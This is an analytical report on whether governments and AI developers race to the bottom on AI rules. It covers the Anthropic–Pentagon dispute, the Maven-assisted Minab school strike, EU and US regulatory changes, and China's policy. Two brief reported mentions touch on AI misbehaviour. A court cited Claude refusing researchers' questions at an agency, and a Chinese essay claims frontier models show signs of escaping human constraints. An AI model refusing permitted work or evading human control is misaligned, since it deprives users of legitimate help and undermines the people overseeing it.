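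Anthropic won the first case. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the measures before her were "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). She permanently blocked them but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

Anthropic lost the second case on 25 September, when a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that, under this law, the Pentagon only had to show that its concern was reasonable, not that Anthropic intended harm. The court cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic's statement that a possible military operation would break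 its terms. The dissenting judge thought this law also required malicious intent.

On 15 October, Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Its challenge was still pending in mid-November (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*). For now, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it.

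Other companies took Anthropic's place. By 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on its classified systems. In October, seventeen former national security officials warned the appeals court that its ruling could discourage safeguards. They argued that no company can promise safe development if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" might lead to such a label, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. But restrictions may also attract customers. Harris and Cho report that public use of Claude surged after the government acted.

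The pressure on Anthropic in this dispute came from a customer in its own country, not from a foreign law. The customer wanted fewer limits partly because it feared foreign rivals. A state can therefore push its own companies to drop safeguards without repealing any law.

### Maven and the Minab school strike

Anthropic objects to autonomous weapons partly on military grounds, because an unreliable weapon can harm the side that uses it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, highly automated American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. An army that skips testing may kill its own soldiers, waste ammunition or start a fight it did not want. If such failures are serious enough, a careful army will do better than a reckless one.

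The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is a limited test of this argument. American forces used Maven, a Palantir system that combines intelligence from many sources and suggests targets. Newsweek reported in November that Maven had helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That averages one target every 86 seconds, but many people work on targets at once, so the figure does not show how long anyone spent checking each one.

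On the first day, American air strikes hit an elementary school in the city of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reported that a UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

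AI's role is less certain. Bloomberg reported Maven had recommended the school as a target, and that Pentagon investigators blamed flawed intelligence, outdated images and overreliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to a September report in Outlook India. The retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, it had in the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

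If the images were out of date, testing the model more thoroughly might not have prevented the strike, because even an accurate model can pick the wrong target from old information. Someone had to check whether the records of the building were still correct. Requiring a person to approve each strike is therefore not enough if that person has no time to check or trusts the system too much. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a Ukrainian drone developer said the strike had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

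The strike also shows a limit to the argument that unreliable weapons harm their owner. The victims were Iranian civilians, and the consequences for the United States were mainly political. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand called the delay in publishing the report "disgraceful", and both houses of Congress drafted provisions to force its release. Armies have a strong reason to avoid shooting down their own aircraft, but a weaker one to prevent deaths on the other side, especially if they can keep the details secret.

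The war also does not show that a more careful army would have lost. The United States was far stronger than Iran and could probably have spent longer checking a school without risking defeat. Hegseth's argument is more plausible in a war against an equally powerful enemy, but there has been no such war to test it.

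## Whether developers move to places with looser rules

Developers can be drawn from a strict country to one with looser rules only if moving frees them from the strict country's rules and costs less than complying. Economists have studied this choice for decades in manufacturing, where a company can build a factory in one country and sell its output in another.

### Pollution havens

A pollution haven is a country that attracts dirty industries because its environmental rules are lax. Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2017), in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness*, reviewed the research and concluded that stricter rules shift some trade, but the effects are small and concentrated in a few industries. In one study, a 1 per cent rise in the cost of controlling pollution in the United States was associated with a rise in net imports of 0.4 per cent from Mexico and 0.6 per cent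 from Canada. Another study of 42 countries found that a 10 per cent wider gap in energy prices between two countries raised imports by 0.2 per cent. These gaps explained only 0.01 per cent of the variation in trade.

One reason is that compliance is cheap compared with a factory's other costs. In 2005 American makers of paper, steel and refined oil spent about 1 per cent of their turnover on meeting environmental rules. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the GDPR raised software companies' variable costs by about 0.6 per cent, which is a similar figure, though it is measured against variable costs rather than turnover.

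The evidence on where companies build is less settled. One study that Dechezleprêtre and Sato reviewed found that differences in environmental rules between American states had no systematic effect on where new factories opened. But within New York State, counties under strict air-quality rules received nearly 63 per cent fewer relocating plants than other counties. Neighbouring counties have similar workers, roads and taxes, so a difference in one rule may decide where a plant moves. Averages across all industries also understate the effect on the most mobile ones. Dechezleprêtre (2020) estimated that, overall, stricter environmental policies accounted for 1 to 3 per cent of the change in manufacturing jobs, trade and investment over twenty years.

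A newer study, Chiappini and Gerard's *Environmental regulation and foreign direct investments* (2025), found a bigger effect on investment across 111 countries from 2001 to 2018. A large rise in its index of climate rules, of one standard deviation, was associated with a 22.3 per cent fall in foreign investment. The link was stronger in emerging economies than in rich ones. Investment was linked to the laws a country had passed, not to the study's measure of enforcement, which compared a country's emissions with what its mix of industries would predict. Chiappini and Gerard tried to rule out other explanations but acknowledge that the link may not be causal. If AI investors behave in the same way, a strict AI law could deter them before any regulator enforces it.

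### Labour standards and being stuck at the bottom

Researchers have studied how governments set labour standards when they fear that companies will move. Davies and Vadlamannati (2013), in *A race to the bottom in labor standards?*, studied 135 countries over 17 years and found that when standards fell elsewhere, a country's own standards tended to fall too. The effect was strongest among developing countries whose standards were already weak, and it appeared more in the enforcement of workers' rights than in the laws themselves. In their 2011 draft, which covered 148 developing countries, a fall of one standard deviation elsewhere lowered a country's own standards by 3.8 per cent. They point out that companies don't have to move for this to happen, as long as politicians believe that they will.

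Koenig-Archibugi (2022), in *Has global trade competition really led to a race to the bottom*, looked instead at countries that compete to export similar products. The study covered most of the world over nearly three decades and found no evidence that this competition had started a race to the bottom in labour standards. Both results could be right, because Davies and Vadlamannati studied competition for investment and gave most weight to what large economies did, while a country's closest export rivals may be small.

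Another possibility is that poor countries are "stuck at the bottom". Gareth Porter argued in *Trade competition and pollution standards* (1999) that industrialising countries keep their pollution standards low because each fears losing business to the others if it tightens alone. Rich countries do not lower theirs to match. In AI, this form of regulatory chill would mean that countries without a safety floor keep delaying one, while the EU keeps its own.

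### What a developer can escape by moving

An AI developer, unlike a factory, can spread its work across several countries. It can collect data in one country, train a model in another, keep its headquarters in a third and sell to customers everywhere, with each activity under different rules.

| Activity | Whose rules apply | What moving would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Mainly those of the country where the people live | Little for public web text, but data about one population has no substitute elsewhere |
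| Training a model | Copyright law where the copying happens; privacy law may follow the company or the people | Little for a company that can rent computing power abroad, billions for one that has to build it |
| Basing the company | Company, tax and employment law; within the EU, the base also decides which privacy regulator leads | Little for a subsidiary, much more for a headquarters and its engineers |
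| Selling the product | Those of the customer's country | The revenue from those customers |

Moving a data centre is a poor way to escape the GDPR, which covers European companies wherever they process data, as well as foreign ones that serve or monitor people in the EU. The law is harder to enforce against companies based outside the EU. Clearview AI, an American face-recognition company, built its database from photographs on the internet, including those of Europeans. The Dutch privacy authority fined it €30.5 million in September 2024, after fines from authorities in Italy, Greece and France. Clearview replied that it had no office or customers in the EU and that the GDPR did not apply to it. OpenAI and Google could not ignore a European fine so easily, because they have offices and millions of users in the EU.

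A company can also choose a lenient regulator without leaving the EU. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold claim that technology companies captured the Irish privacy authority to prevent enforcement of the GDPR. The Irish authority has been tougher on AI, however. It got Meta to delay training on Europeans' posts and X to suspend some of its training on personal data.

The EU's safety rules for general models apply to developers that put a model on the EU market, wherever they trained it. The rules are easier to avoid in one respect, because a developer that sells only elsewhere, or keeps its best model for its own use, may not have to follow them.

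### Where developers train their models

The clearest evidence that rules affect where developers train comes from copyright law, not from privacy or ethics rules. Copyright law usually depends on where the copying takes place, so a company can avoid a strict country's law by training elsewhere. The UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that officials know of no frontier training in British data centres, although companies and staff in Britain help to develop frontier models. *Permission to Learn*, a report from the think tank Onward, blames British copyright law for the lack of training there and cites Stability AI, a London company that says it trains entirely abroad.

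OpenAI made a similar argument to the British government in its *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025). It wrote that developers choose where to train based on how clear the rules are, how much infrastructure costs and how easy it is to comply. It also said it could invest in American data centres because American copyright law has exceptions, such as fair use, that protect AI development.

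OpenAI was asking for a broad exemption from copyright, so it had reason to exaggerate. Copyright Agency, which represents rights holders, has the opposite interest. Its *New UK report finds tech companies' economic modelling defective* (2026) promotes a study that criticised the technology companies for treating copyright as the main constraint on British AI, when skills, computing power, energy and land also hold it back. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) predicts that flexible copyright law will attract AI development but describes its evidence on the effects in Britain as "limited and uncertain".

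The British case also shows that engineers can stay in London while their company trains its models in an American data centre. Companies that can rent a data centre can therefore move training more easily than the price of one suggests. A company that has already spent billions on its own data centre is unlikely to abandon it, so looser rules probably have more influence on where companies build next.

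Some Chinese companies have moved training abroad to get chips rather than looser rules. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in South-East Asia to use Nvidia chips, which American export controls kept out of China. A developer that moved to avoid privacy law would usually gain much less.

No frontier developer is widely known to have moved its training out of a country because of privacy or ethics rules. This is weak evidence that it never happens, because developers rarely publish where they trained a model or why, and a company that chose Texas over Germany from the start would not count as having moved. Europe also had few frontier developers to lose. The most prominent, Mistral, has stayed in Paris and invested in a data centre nearby.

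### Threats to leave and delayed launches

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company could "cease operating" in the EU if it was unable to comply with the planned AI Act, as Perrigo (2023) reported in *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns*. Two days later Altman wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave, according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation*. The company later opened an office in Dublin, made its Irish subsidiary responsible for Europeans' data and signed the EU's code of practice for general models.

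Even so, the threat may have helped OpenAI. European lawmakers were still negotiating the Act, and Altman said he had heard that they would soften the draft.

Companies have more often launched products late in Europe or withheld them:

| Product | First launch | Availability in the EU | Rules involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Privacy; the Irish regulator had asked for more information |
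| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025, with fewer features | Mainly privacy |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | Spring 2025 | Competition |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 models that process images | September 2024 | Licence excluded people and companies based in the EU | Mainly privacy |

Lancieri and colleagues mention Meta and Apple as companies that held back their AI in Europe because of legal uncertainty. Apple objected to competition law, which requires it to make its devices work with rivals' products. It argued that this could weaken its users' privacy, and so presented itself as the stricter party on privacy.

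A delayed launch is different from a relocation. Meta was already developing its models mainly in the United States, and withholding one from Europeans lost it potential users without helping it build the next one faster. The main effect on the rules is political, since European businesses that cannot use a new model have a reason to complain to their governments.

Companies rarely leave a large market completely. Google closed its search engine in mainland China in 2010 because it was no longer willing to censor results, and gave up a huge number of potential customers. A company would have to find the EU's rules very costly or very objectionable to leave the EU market.

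### When companies follow strict rules everywhere

The Brussels effect works in the opposite direction from regulatory arbitrage. The legal scholar Anu Bradford, who named it in 2012, described five conditions for it. The market must be large, and its government must be willing to set strict rules and able to enforce them. The rules must apply to something that can't easily move away, such as consumers. Companies must also find it easier to follow one standard everywhere than to make a different version for each market.

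The EU has about 450 million people, most of whom will not move abroad for better AI products. Whether AI meets the last condition depends on the rule. Training a frontier model is so expensive that a developer is unlikely to do it separately for each market, and it makes little sense to test a model for dangerous capabilities in one market and ignore the results in another. Rules about testing should therefore spread easily to other markets. A company can vary age checks, privacy settings and launch dates by country at much lower cost.

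OpenAI predicted that developers with a European presence would probably adopt whatever standards the EU accepted for labelling AI-generated content, and advised Britain not to write its own. It also warned that developers would probably "deprioritize the market" if Britain demanded more sensitive information about training than other places did. A strict rule is more likely to spread from a market that companies need.

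### The EU's code of practice and California's law

A code of practice fills in many details of the duties that the EU's AI Act sets for general-purpose models. Independent experts drafted the code, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which covers only the most capable models. Developers who sign the safety chapter promise to assess four kinds of danger: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber-attacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They also promise to decide in advance how much risk they will accept, to protect their models from theft and to report serious incidents.

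Signing is voluntary, but the Act is not. A company that refuses still has to show that it complies, without the code to rely on. By August 2025 the main developers had made different choices:

- **Signed in full:** OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, among others.
- **Signed in part:** xAI, which accepted only the safety and security chapter and criticised other parts as harmful to innovation.
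- **Refused:** Meta, which said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.
- **Absent from the list:** the leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba.

xAI's choice suggests that rules on training data can be harder for a developer to accept than rules on catastrophic risk. It may also mean that the safety chapter asked for little that xAI found costly. Meta did not leave Europe after refusing, so its decision was not an example of regulatory arbitrage. The missing Chinese developers are a bigger gap, particularly those that publish their models for anyone to download, because Europeans can use such a model without the developer running a service in the EU.

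California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. All covered developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company with billions in revenue.

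SB 53 is mainly a transparency law. It sets no maximum level of risk, but a developer that publishes its own limit and then breaks it can be fined. The law also applies to companies with headquarters outside California, so a developer that moved to Texas but kept Californian customers would probably still have to comply. The Trump administration wants to override state AI laws, and a change in federal law might free developers from SB 53.

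### One framework for two laws

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is a single document meant to satisfy both California's SB 53 and the EU code. Both influences are visible in it. Its definition of loss of control closely follows the wording of SB 53, and includes behaviour that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Harmful manipulation is on the EU's list of dangers but has no category of its own in SB 53.

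OpenAI's treatment of manipulation is the best evidence here of a Brussels effect. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked by its main safety framework, and the EU code seems to have brought a related danger back into the company's formal commitments. The change is modest, because OpenAI defines three levels of capability for each of the other dangers but calls its approach to manipulation exploratory. It also thinks monitoring for manipulation after release may work better than testing for it beforehand.

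Other commitments apply only in the EU. OpenAI promises to update its safety report on a model if it has reason to think its earlier judgement of the risk no longer holds, but only for models subject to the EU's AI Act. Its Irish subsidiary is legally responsible for following the EU code, and an American company is responsible for following SB 53. But OpenAI sells largely the same models in Europe and America, so an updated report could still help people outside the EU.

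It is hard to tell how much either law changed OpenAI's behaviour. The company describes the framework as a record of its current processes, and its older safety framework remains in force. Because OpenAI is based in San Francisco, California's law would have required it to publish something similar even without EU rules. If California's law no longer applied, outsiders could see which commitments the company kept for American users because of EU rules alone.

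### Arbitrage against fragmentation

*AI regulation* (2025), by Lancieri and colleagues, describes regulation as a game between governments and companies. When a government regulates, companies either comply or find a way round the rules. The government can tolerate this avoidance or extend its rules to activity abroad. If it extends them, companies may comply, build a separate version for that country or leave. Doing little invites arbitrage, but doing a lot risks fragmentation, in which each country has its own rules and products and companies lose the savings of building one model for everyone.

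British copyright law currently lets a developer train a model abroad and then sell it in Britain. The government considered requiring developers to follow British copyright law when training any model they sell in Britain, even if they train it abroad. This would remove the advantage of going abroad, but the government warned that some developers might then delay releasing their best models in Britain or withdraw from the country. By March 2026 it had no preferred option. The courts may settle part of the question first, since Mondaq's *Where are we on copyright and AI in the UK* notes that before December 2026 judges were due to hear an appeal by Getty Images about models trained abroad.

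Lancieri and colleagues doubt that the EU's AI rules will spread through a Brussels effect, because governments now treat AI as a matter of national power. They expect countries to insist on their own rules for things like training data and computing infrastructure, and to cooperate only where the benefit is clear. China's limits on sending data abroad and the delayed launches in Europe fit this prediction for data. Safety rules have diverged less than they feared, at least between the EU and California, because the same tests can satisfy both. But Lancieri and colleagues also warn that countries' rules could become similar because companies persuade all of them to require very little.

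## Whether governments loosen their rules to keep up

Few developers have moved to escape strict AI rules, but governments may still lower their standards if politicians believe companies will leave or rivals will pull ahead. Davies and Vadlamannati made this point about labour standards.

If governments are in a race to the bottom on AI safety, there should be three signs of it. Governments would loosen their rules soon after their rivals did. Officials would cite those rivals as a reason. The rules they cut would include protections against serious harm. Any one of these signs alone is weak evidence, because several governments may loosen their rules at about the same time under lobbying from the same companies, and a minister who already wants less regulation may cite competition with China to justify it.

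### Japan's exemption for AI development

On 10 July 2026 Japan's parliament amended its privacy law to let businesses collect and share personal data without people's consent, provided they use it only for statistics or AI development. According to Jiji Press' *Japan Eases Privacy Rules to Boost AI Development*, the exemption is meant to make Japan more competitive in the global AI race. Four opposition parties voted against the bill because they thought it could harm the public.

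*AI developers in Japan face web disclosures to train on data* (Rijo, 2026) describes two uses of the exemption. A developer can copy sensitive information that is already public, such as someone's medical history or criminal record, from websites. A company can also give personal data to another company, so several retailers could pool their customers' purchase records to train a model. Both would normally require consent. Under draft rules that the privacy regulator's staff set out on 1 October, companies that share data under the exemption would have to name themselves and describe the arrangement on a web page that search engines can read.

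The amendment makes personal data easier to use, but it also introduces surcharges for serious violations and new rules on children's data and facial features. Jiji Press mentions a global race but doesn't name a country whose rules Japan had to match. Japan also didn't cut any duty to test models for dangerous capabilities, because it had no binding duty of that kind.

### The EU's plans for personal data

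In November 2025 the European Commission proposed two sets of changes to EU digital law. The AI Omnibus amends the AI Act and is already law. The Data Omnibus would amend the GDPR but still needs approval from the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments.

The most disputed part of the Data Omnibus is the Commission's proposal to write into the GDPR that companies may rely on legitimate interest as a ground for using personal data to develop and operate AI. In April 2026 the member states opposed the clause outright, as Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported. In May Cyprus, which then held the Council's presidency, moved the idea to a recital, a non-binding explanatory passage that can guide judges. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complained that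 most of what remained of the Commission's reforms had ended up in recitals and guidance. Ireland took over the presidency in July, restored the clause in September as Article 88 bis, and on 21 October got the member states to agree on a negotiating position.

Accounts of the position differ widely. The campaign group noyb says the position would automatically give companies an overriding legitimate interest whenever they use or train AI, according to Cybernews' *AI companies could gain wider access to Europeans' personal data*. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a law firm's briefing, mentions only "clarifications" of the legal basis.

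The wording lies somewhere between the two. A company that relies on legitimate interest must define a real and lawful interest, show that it needs the data to pursue that interest, and show that people's rights do not outweigh it. European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut* examines the draft of 2 October, whose Article 88 bis keeps all three requirements. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that the final agreement on data protection matches the compromise known by early October. People keep their right to object. noyb's description goes too far, because a company that used data it did not need, or that harmed people too much, would still break the law.

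But the clause would do more than clarify. The Commission's version would have settled in advance that a company's interest was legitimate in anything involving AI. European Law Blog argues that the Council's shorter version reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A regulator who already accepts AI as a legitimate purpose may be less strict about whether the company needs the data and whether people's rights outweigh its interest. The clause also covers the operation of AI, so it would apply to what people type into a chatbot, including details about other people.

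Two less prominent changes matter more for safety. One concerns pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces a person's name. The Commission had proposed narrowing the definition of personal data. The Council kept the existing definition but added an article under which the same records could be personal data for a company that can link the codes to names, but not for a developer that has no reasonable way to do so. That developer would have no GDPR duties for those records, not even a duty to keep them secure. Lewis Silkin notes that this distinction reflects a ruling by the EU's highest court.

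The Council would also weaken the rules on reporting data breaches. Companies would have 96 hours instead of 72 to tell the authorities about a leak of personal data. They would have to report only leaks likely to put people at high risk, so the authorities would learn about fewer security failures.

None of this is law yet. Parliament should settle its position in February 2027, according to Rudl, and EU leaders want to finish the whole simplification programme by the end of that year. In June 2026, a joint draft from two parliamentary committees kept most of the GDPR's safeguards on people's rights and automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). But most members of the European People's Party, the largest group, have tended to favour looser digital rules, according to a noyb announcement summarised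 by The Paypers.

The official reason for the changes is competitiveness. A May 2026 draft by the Council of the EU refers to the Union's "competitiveness challenge", though it adds that high standards can give an advantage to companies that meet them. Article 88 bis seems poorly suited to catching up with foreign rivals, because it would help any developer that holds a lot of data about Europeans, and the biggest American technology companies hold more than most. Max Schrems, noyb's chairman, called it "the biggest gift that EU Member States have ever made to US Big Tech".

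### The delay to the AI Act

The AI Omnibus became law after the Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026. It mainly postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Systems that affect fundamental rights, such as those used in hiring, now have until December 2027 to comply, 16 months later than planned. Those built into regulated products, such as medical devices, have until August 2028, a year later.

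The delay had a practical reason. The duties were about to start before the technical standards that tell companies how to meet them were ready, which Caroli says most people involved considered unworkable. Companies also wanted much more than extra time, and Parliament took up their demands by trying to remove twelve sectors with their own safety laws from the Act's framework. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, lobbied other governments and the Commission in person, and France and Italy came to support his position. In the end, only machinery left the framework, and the Commission must write AI requirements for it by August 2028.

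After the Grok scandal, lawmakers also added a ban on tools that create sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban applies from December 2026 and requires providers to take steps to stop their systems from producing such images. The Omnibus weakened the duty to train staff to use AI and widened the exception for bias testing. Caroli concludes that the Act's core requirements remain the same in substance. The deal also kept the duties on developers of the most capable general models.

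The AI Omnibus is one of ten packages the Commission has proposed since February 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). Others deal with farming, chemicals, cars and defence. Fear of losing an AI race can't explain why the EU wants simpler rules for food and feed, though it may explain why the digital packages received so much attention.

In February 2025 the European Commission had also announced it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. That same week US Vice President JD Vance warned European leaders in Paris against excessive regulation. The timing suggests American pressure, but the Commission's stated reason was that it saw no prospect of agreement, and the proposal had stalled well before Vance spoke.

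### Frontier safety duties in the United States and Britain

The clearest example of a government removing a safety duty on frontier AI developers comes from the United States. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. His administration's AI Action Plan, published that July and titled "Winning the Race", made global dominance in AI its main goal.

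Rivalry with China was openly part of the argument, but the order of events does not fit a race to the bottom. China softened its draft rules on generative AI in July 2023, and Biden added a duty three months later. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects many statements about the race by American politicians and companies, most of which concern China's ambitions and progress rather than lax Chinese rules. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing on AI in May 2025, he warned against "European-style regulations".

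Congress has not passed a general AI safety law, so states have written their own, and the administration has tried to stop them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. One lobbyist for the ban argued that "a fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down" in a race with China, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *The AI Race Isn't Real*. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1.

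In December 2025, Trump tried another way to limit state AI laws. He signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge them in court and threatened some states with the loss of broadband funding. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and about a week later New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which requires large frontier developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The act takes effect in January 2027, a year after California's SB 53.

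A national law could replace these state laws without lowering safety if its duties were at least as strict. Developers would then have one set of rules to follow, and people in the other states would gain protection. The ten-year ban would have removed state duties without replacing them with federal ones.

Britain is the best example of one government holding back after another loosened its rules. In July 2024 its new Labour government promised binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models. In February 2025, a month after Trump revoked Biden's AI order, *The Guardian* reported that ministers had delayed the planned bill. Unnamed Labour sources told the paper that ministers wanted to align with the Trump administration and feared making Britain less attractive to AI companies. The government had still not introduced the bill by the end of 2025. Because Britain delayed new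 rules but didn't repeal any, this is a case of regulatory chill.

Britain has also loosened its privacy law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 eased limits on automated decisions and made clear that commercial research can count as scientific research. Much of the act came from a bill that the previous Conservative government introduced in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, to take advantage of Britain's departure from the EU.

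South Korea has tightened some rules and moved to loosen others. Its AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 and requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce risks, but the government promised not to fine anyone for at least a year. The privacy regulator has proposed letting companies, with its approval, train AI on personal data they collected for another purpose. But parliament has raised the maximum fine for the worst data breaches to 10 per cent of turnover.

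### Where governments have added rules

China, the rival that American politicians cite most often, has been adding rules. Companies must file details of their algorithms with the government and pass a security assessment before they launch chatbots and similar services that could influence public opinion. Since September 2025 they have also had to label AI-generated content.

China has loosened these rules at least once. A draft of its 2023 rules on generative AI would have required companies to get approval before launching any service and to ensure that everything their models produced was true. The final version dropped both requirements but kept the content rules, filing and security assessments. Abiri thinks the same reasoning drives policy in Beijing and Washington, but concedes that scholars have to infer China's motives from public statements and changes to drafts. He also cites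 the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang's view that China's lenient approach may give its companies a short-term advantage. China could equally have dropped the requirement for true output to correct a mistake in the draft, since no developer can guarantee that a language model will always be right.

More recent statements from China point towards stricter rules. On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. That month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank,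 called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

Eco-Business' *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI*, an opinion article from October 2026, argues that China already has an extensive framework for AI risks. That is true of political content and fraud, but much less so of biological weapons or loss of control. An essay in a party journal also does not bind any developer. China's leaders have called for both speed and caution. Abiri notes that in April 2025 President Xi Jinping urged officials to master advanced chips and software and warned of AI's "unprecedented risks". These statements at least make it harder to argue that China would accept any danger to win.

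The Trump administration has also started asking more of developers. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the president. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after that deadline, so the companies have to choose auditors before those standards are settled.

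The Accord is voluntary, so a company that broke its promise would not break the law, though it might anger the president and lose government business. The administration could enforce the Accord strictly against a company it disliked and overlook the same failure by another. If the law set a minimum safety standard, a court could decide whether a company had met it.

A second voluntary agreement, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, followed on 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised outside testing "where appropriate" and the sharing of alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that the Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The phrase "where appropriate" leaves each company to decide when testing is needed. Without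 the two leading AI powers, the Call does little to reassure a government that its main rival will be careful.

### Competition, lobbying and unworkable rules

The table compares the main examples of loosening with what a race between governments would look like.

| Change | Did a rival loosen first? | Reason | Duties affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's consent exemption (2026) | No clear example | Competitiveness in the global AI race | Privacy |
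| EU Council's position on the GDPR (2026) | No clear example | Competitiveness and simpler rules | Privacy, including breach reporting |
| EU's AI Omnibus (2026) | No clear example | Competitiveness and unfinished standards | High-risk systems |
| US repeal of safety reporting (2025) | No clear example | American dominance in AI | Frontier safety |
| Failed US ban on state AI laws (2025) | No clear example | Race with China and conflicting state laws | All state AI rules, including frontier safety |
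| Britain's delayed frontier bill (2025) | Yes, the United States | Closeness to Washington and appeal to AI companies, according to unnamed sources | Frontier safety duties that did not yet exist |

Only Britain's delay shows the whole pattern, and there the government did not remove a duty but failed to add one. The public record contains much more evidence of a general fear of falling behind than of governments matching one another's rules, though the other governments may have watched their rivals' laws more closely than they admitted.

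Lobbying better explains some of the details. Companies can cite foreign competition to argue for changes they would want anyway. In March 2025 Google asked the American government to override state laws on frontier models so that American AI could thrive. OpenAI suggested a voluntary partnership between companies and the federal government and argued that state rules could undermine national security. Anthropic asked the government to remove barriers to the rapid use of AI and warned that American developers might have to move abroad if they could not get enough energy. Abiri quotes all three submissions.

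Lobbying could also explain Article 88 bis, since it would help American companies as well as European ones. More than 30 industry associations signed a joint appeal about the Data Omnibus, according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus*. At the end of June 2026, Germany and seven other countries got the Council to postpone its vote, which the associations welcomed. Ireland restored the AI clause two months later. This sequence suggests that lobbying may have played a part, but it doesn't show what changed the governments' minds. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the final position. Rudl reports that Germany had wanted the effects assessed first and websites to have more freedom to ask again about tracking.

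AI companies sometimes ask for stricter rules. By late 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was proposing mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block dangerous training. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. The suspicion is reasonable, because a large developer can afford duties that would ruin a small rival, but a government would still have to judge whether the tests would make AI safer.

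Some rules also needed correcting. The AI Act's deadline came before the standards were ready, which was a problem regardless of any fear of China. Extending the deadline repairs the rule if the duty then takes effect, but amounts to removing it if governments keep postponing the duty. Whether the duty takes effect in December 2027 will therefore be a better test of the AI Omnibus than the vote that adopted it.

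These explanations can also work together. A government that fears falling behind is more likely to believe companies that complain about a rule, and a badly designed rule makes their complaints more convincing.

### The argument over leading and regulating

American officials who want lighter rules usually argue that regulation slows development and that losing to China would be worse than the risks of moving fast. Vance said in Paris that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He has also argued that if the United States stopped to deal with safety, it could find itself "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", meaning AI under Chinese control. Democrats also worry about China. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic Senate leader, has warned that falling behind China on AI would mean falling behind everywhere. But Democrats have been more willing to argue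 that guardrails can help America lead.

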